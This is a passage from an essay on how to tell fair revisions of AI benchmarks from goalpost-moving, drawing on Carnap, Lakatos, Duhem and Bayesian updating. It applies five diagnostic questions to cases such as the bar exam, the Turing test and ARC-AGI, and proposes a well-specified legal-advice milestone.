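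His first claim was false, but at least it was about the people of Scotland. Nothing could refute the second, because he would not count any culprit as a true Scotsman, so it tells us only how he uses the term. Someone makes the same move if they say that no machine can write real poetry and their only objection to a good poem is that a machine wrote it.

Changing a definition after meeting a counterexample can also be reasonable. Anderson (2017) argues in *Is Flew’s No True Scotsman Fallacy a true fallacy?* that the Scotsman's move isn't always a fallacy, for instance when people are discussing how to classify something.

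### What makes a redefinition useful

Rudolf Carnap called replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one *explication*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, you first use examples to clarify what you need the old concept for, and replace it only if it is too inexact for that purpose. The new concept should be more exact, reasonably close to the old one, fruitful in research and as simple as those aims allow.

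Carnap's example was whales, which people ordinarily called fish, but which biologists stopped counting as fish because excluding them was more useful. Anyone who had claimed that all fish breathe through gills could then dismiss whales as not really fish, much as the Scotsman dismissed the man in Aberdeen. But the biologists' classification helps people learn about animals, whereas the label "true Scotsman" implies only that a man hasn't done anything the speaker disapproves of. If you hear that a newly discovered sea creature is a mammal, you can expect it to have lungs and to feed its young on milk.

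The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many of the original problems existed only because ordinary words are imprecise. Strawson's objection fits some arguments about AI well. If someone asks whether a program is as clever as most people, replying that it hasn't reached the 99th percentile of skilled adults gives a precise answer to a different question.

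### Changes that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos wrote a dialogue in which a class discusses polyhedra, solids with flat faces. According to a famous formula, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6. Then one student describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the result is 4.

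Another student, Delta, calls this shape a monster, says it was never a polyhedron, and offers a new definition that excludes it. His classmates find more exceptions, and he offers more definitions, until one of them asks sarcastically why he doesn't define a polyhedron as anything that fits the formula. The teacher also has to repair a step in his proof, but he admits he is replacing it. He says "intellectual honesty prevents me from making surreptitious changes in my position" by claiming to have meant something else all along.

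Scientists also protect their theories. In Lakatos's 1973 radio lecture *Science and Pseudoscience*, a follower of Newton who finds a planet off its predicted course keeps Newton's theory. He may propose that an unknown planet is pulling the first one off course, and calculate where the unknown planet should be. Lakatos approves of this because astronomers can then look for it. He calls a series of such changes progressive if they predict new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if they only adjust the theory to fit what people already know.

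We can ask the same of a critic who says that a model passed an exam by memorising the answers. If she is right, the model should do much worse on new questions that people find no harder, and she will have discovered something about the model. If the model does just as well and she then finds another reason to dismiss the exam, she is behaving more like Delta.

### How much a pass should change your mind

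Suppose a critic believes that a machine lacks general ability and that a certain test would reveal this. If the machine passes, at least one of these beliefs is probably wrong. Philosophers call the problem of working out which one Duhem's problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Duhem's problem revisited*, Dietrich and Honenberger (2018) agree with him that logic alone can't solve it and that people need further information to decide which belief is wrong.

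Probability can help tell a refinement from an evasion. Gershman (2019) argues that a person can rationally resist evidence against a belief if she was already confident of it and is willing to doubt the assumptions around it. In the earlier example, the sceptic and the enthusiast trusted the test equally but disagreed about the machine. Here the critic's opinion of the machine stays fixed while her trust in the test varies.

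Suppose she gives the machine a 5% chance of having general ability. She thinks that a machine with the ability would pass 90% of the time, and one without it only 2% of the time. If the machine passes, the probability that it has the ability should become

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.045/0.064,

or about 70%. Now suppose she had given even odds beforehand that the test was weak, meaning that a machine without the ability would pass it half the time. Averaging the two possibilities, such a machine has a 26% chance of passing. The 0.02 in the formula becomes 0.26, and the answer falls to about 15%. The probability that the test was weak rises from 50% to about 89%.

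In-between cases give in-between results:

| Chance the test is weak, before | Machine has the ability, after a pass | Test was weak, after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 1% | 66% | 8% |
| 10% | 41% | 47% |
| 50% | 15% | 89% |

If the machine passes, a person in the bottom row can reasonably say that the test was probably no good. A person in the second row can't, because if she was 99% sure of the test last week, she should now think that the machine probably has the ability, even if this surprises her.

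But suppose she then learns that the test questions had leaked into the machine's training data, so the test was certainly weak. This new evidence should lower her 66% to about 9%. She doesn't need to have doubted the test before to justify the change, because anyone could have discovered the leak without knowing the machine's score.

Even then, 9% is more than the 5% she started with, and each further pass raises it. Suppose she gives even odds that each new test is weak. After one pass her probability is 15%, after two it is 39%, after three 69% and after four 88%. So a critic can doubt each test and still must eventually be convinced. This assumes that the tests don't share a weakness. If the machine passes all four with the same trick, the last three passes raise her probability much less.

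But she can make up the 50% after the machine has passed. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that this kind of reconstruction doesn't solve Duhem's problem, because it doesn't settle which belief people *ought* to blame. People can excuse almost any belief by choosing the right numbers, so the calculation works best as a check on those who wrote down their doubts in advance.

Roitblat (2025) raises a broader doubt in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. He says that nobody can infer how a machine passed a test from the fact that it passed, just as you can't infer who took the cookies from the fact that they are missing. He thinks that people who are said to be moving the goalposts are tacitly recognizing this. He is right that a pass doesn't prove general ability, but it can still be strong evidence, as the 70% shows. The harder it is for a machine to pass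 without general ability, the stronger the evidence.

Roitblat suggests another way to pass the first version of ARC-AGI. A developer could generate the possible grid patterns and pay people to label them with the rules they might illustrate. The model would then only have to report the labellers' answers. This is a reason to think the test might be weak, but he presents it as a plausible scenario and gives no evidence that anyone did it.

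### Five questions

These ideas suggest five questions to ask somebody who has raised the standard.

1. **Did anyone state the higher standard before the result?** If so, the result can't have prompted it. Earlier doubts about the old test also count, since they put the critic nearer the bottom of the table.
2. **Is there a reason for the change apart from the result?** A leaked exam is one. So is a prediction about what else the machine will fail at, provided that somebody checks it.
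3. **Would the critic apply the standard to humans?** If most people would fail, it has probably drifted too far from what "human-level" meant. She may ask more of the machine for a reason that would also apply to a person in the same position, such as a candidate who had seen the exam paper.
4. **Does she concede the earlier claim?** Lakatos's teacher admits that he has replaced a step. Someone who said that no program would pass the bar exam should admit to having been wrong before explaining why passing it matters less than she had thought.
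5. **Has she specified what would meet the new standard?** If no result could, she is in the Scotsman's position.

The fourth question is often the most useful because it is the easiest to ask, and an honest critic gives up very little by answering it. She can say "yes, it beats most people, and I was wrong about that" and still ask how it compares with specialists.

### The questions applied

Here are the answers for five familiar cases. The bar exam has two rows because Martínez changed the comparison group in two different ways.

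| Change | Stated earlier? | Reason apart from the result? | Applied to humans? | Earlier claim conceded? | Clear what would meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: beat the champion | Yes, by 1957 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Bar exam: rank among July candidates | Yes, in effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bar exam: rank among those who passed | No | Yes, if the question is about lawyers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
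| Turing test: expert judges | Partly | Yes | Yes | Depends on the critic | Yes, if the pass mark stays the same |
| Fiction: match a world-class novelist | No | Partly | Depends on the claim | Yes | Partly |
| ARC-AGI: later versions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | For each version, but not for the series |

Chess is the easiest, because nobody who held out for a win over Kasparov was raising the standard.

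The July figures for the bar exam are nearly as clear a case, since they only test OpenAI's claim on the group it was about. Ranking GPT-4 among those who passed addresses a new question, which is fair as long as nobody treats the result as refuting the original claim.

The demand for expert judges is harder to assess because Turing wanted average ones, so a critic can't cite Turing to support it. But people had doubts about the judges well before GPT-4.5 passed in 2025. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a 2023 essay, blamed unqualified judges for early reports of programs passing the test, some of them from the 1960s. The test also holds humans to the same standard, since real people have to convince the same judges. The critic still has to accept that GPT-4.5 fooled ordinary people for five minutes. If she says it never passed anything, she is evading the result.

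Marco and colleagues raised the standard openly when they chose a prize-winning novelist, Patricio Pron, and they kept the earlier result, so they weren't evading it. Pron is a fair opponent if the claim is that AI can write as well as the best authors. But somebody else could misuse the contest to argue that AI can't write creatively at all. Hardly anyone could beat Pron, and we don't conclude that hardly anyone is creative. Marco and colleagues also left open how close a program's marks would have to come to Pron's to count as matching him.

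The ARC-AGI series gets the most mixed answers. The designers have kept testing ordinary people and acknowledged Astra's result as a milestone, but Lakatos would also ask whether their doubts about earlier versions predicted anything. If success on the first version came from a narrow skill, reasoning models should have done badly on new puzzles that people could still solve, and at first they did. This prediction was less risky than it sounds, because the designers were looking for puzzles that are hard for machines. Their prediction about how many moves AI would need on the third version was riskier, and it failed.

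The ARC series still has no stated end. But unless its versions share a shortcut, the designers should become more confident that AI has the ability they are testing for each time it passes one. Critics can fairly ask them how much more confident they are now than in 2019.

### When people lower the standard

The same questions apply to people who lower the standard and then declare success. The third becomes whether they would accept the lower standard for a rival's system, and the fourth becomes whether they admit that the machine didn't meet the old one.

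Jensen Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" does badly because he gave no standard to examine. The reported definition of AGI in terms of $100 billion in profits is exact, but Strawson's complaint about changing the subject applies to it in full.

It is less clear whether dropping physical tasks from definitions of AGI, after machines had proved bad at handling objects, is a refinement or an evasion. A definition limited to cognitive tasks may well be useful, but anyone who once expected AGI to cook dinner should say, before announcing success on the narrower definition, that this hasn't happened.

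An easier standard can also be a correction. After its model scored poorly, OpenAI complained that ARC's official set-up made the model forget its reasoning. OpenAI was an interested party, but it had a reason that didn't depend on the score, and it could test the prediction that followed. The same model's score tripled when two settings were changed.

The arithmetic is similar too. Suppose an enthusiast is 95% sure that a machine has general ability, and it fails the test from the earlier example. If he trusted the test, he should now be about 66% sure. If he had given even odds beforehand that the test was unfair, meaning that half of the machines with the ability would fail it, he should still be about 85% sure. Like the sceptic, he is entitled to this excuse only if he had the doubt before he saw the score.

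### Where the questions give no verdict

The questions apply to individuals, whereas complaints about moved goalposts are usually about "people" or "the critics". If one philosopher said in 2015 that passing the bar exam would show intelligence, and another says in 2026 that it doesn't, neither has changed her mind. To tell whether someone has moved the goalposts, you need to know what that person said before, and most people never wrote it down.

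The answers can also conflict, and I know of no good way to combine them. The first question is especially easy to overrate, because a standard's age doesn't determine whether it is good. In Carnap's example, it doesn't matter whether any biologist had announced a plan to reclassify whales.

The fifth question can be unfair to people who are right too early. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the example of Copernicus. If the earth goes round the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody could detect this for nearly three centuries, until astronomers with better instruments did so in 1838. Lakatos therefore thought that judgements about whether a line of research is progressing are matters of degree and can reverse. Similarly, a critic who feels that something is missing from current AI, but can't yet design a test for it,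 might turn out to be right. Until then, other people needn't treat her hunch as a result.

Roitblat is a borderline case. He says no set of benchmarks could demonstrate general intelligence, which sounds like a standard nothing could meet. But he also calls for carefully constructed experiments to find out whether an ability is general. If somebody designed such an experiment and he agreed to it beforehand, his position would become testable.

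Some disagreements may remain even when both sides are completely honest. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which competent people go on disputing because they use the words to praise things as well as to describe them. Two people could agree about everything a machine can do, answer all five questions openly and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

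### Writing a milestone that needs fewer revisions

These arguments are easier to prevent than to settle. Anyone who writes a milestone should start by specifying which humans, which tasks, and how much access and effort each side gets, because "human-level" leaves these details out.

*Toward Better AI Milestones* adds that a milestone should test the ability people care about instead of a proxy, and should rule out flukes. It mentions *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book written by a simple program called Racter and published in 1984. The book technically met the milestone of a computer writing a book, but people were interested only because a computer had written it. A better milestone would have required the book to succeed with readers who didn't know that.

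The essay also identifies a problem with using real work as a test. If the measure is the share of open requests on software projects that AI can handle, the score could stay near zero even as AI improves, because AI clears the easy requests and leaves the hard ones open. Counting the share of completed requests that AI handled without help avoids this, though it measures all the AI tools in use rather than any particular model.

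By the essay's own account, only two of its milestones met all its conditions: acing the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house. Even the Putnam may not qualify, since a mathematics competition is the sort of artificial test that the essay warns against. Perhaps no milestone can be realistic, precise and hard to cheat at once, in which case anyone who proposes one should at least say which of these qualities they gave up.

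A milestone for legal advice might look like this:

- **Task:** Answer 200 questions that tenants have brought to an advice centre, all collected after the model's training ended.
- **Humans:** Ordinary adults with web access, newly qualified lawyers, and housing specialists. Each group gets the same papers and an hour per question, and earns a bonus for good answers.
- **Marking:** Three housing lawyers mark every answer without knowing who or what wrote it.
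- **Result:** The program matches a group if its average mark is at least as high as that group's. The organisers report all three comparisons, whatever happens.
- **Meaning:** Matching the new lawyers would show that the program can answer written questions of this kind as well as they can. It wouldn't show that it can run a case.
- **Doubts:** Before the test, supporters and critics each write down how likely they think it is that a program could pass without understanding housing law, and how it might do so.
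- **Revisions:** If more than ten questions turn out to have leaked, or to have wrong official answers, the organisers drop them and recalculate everyone's marks. They do this whether the program passed or failed. Any harder test gets a new name, and the old result stays on record.

Critics could still ask for specialists after the program matched the new lawyers, but the specialists would already be on the list. They could also ask whether the program can run a case, and nobody could accuse them of inventing the distinction afterwards. The main drawback is the time required. If each group had 20 people and everyone answered all the questions, the participants alone would need up to 12,000 hours. The questions would also be much less useful for testing later models once anyone had published them.
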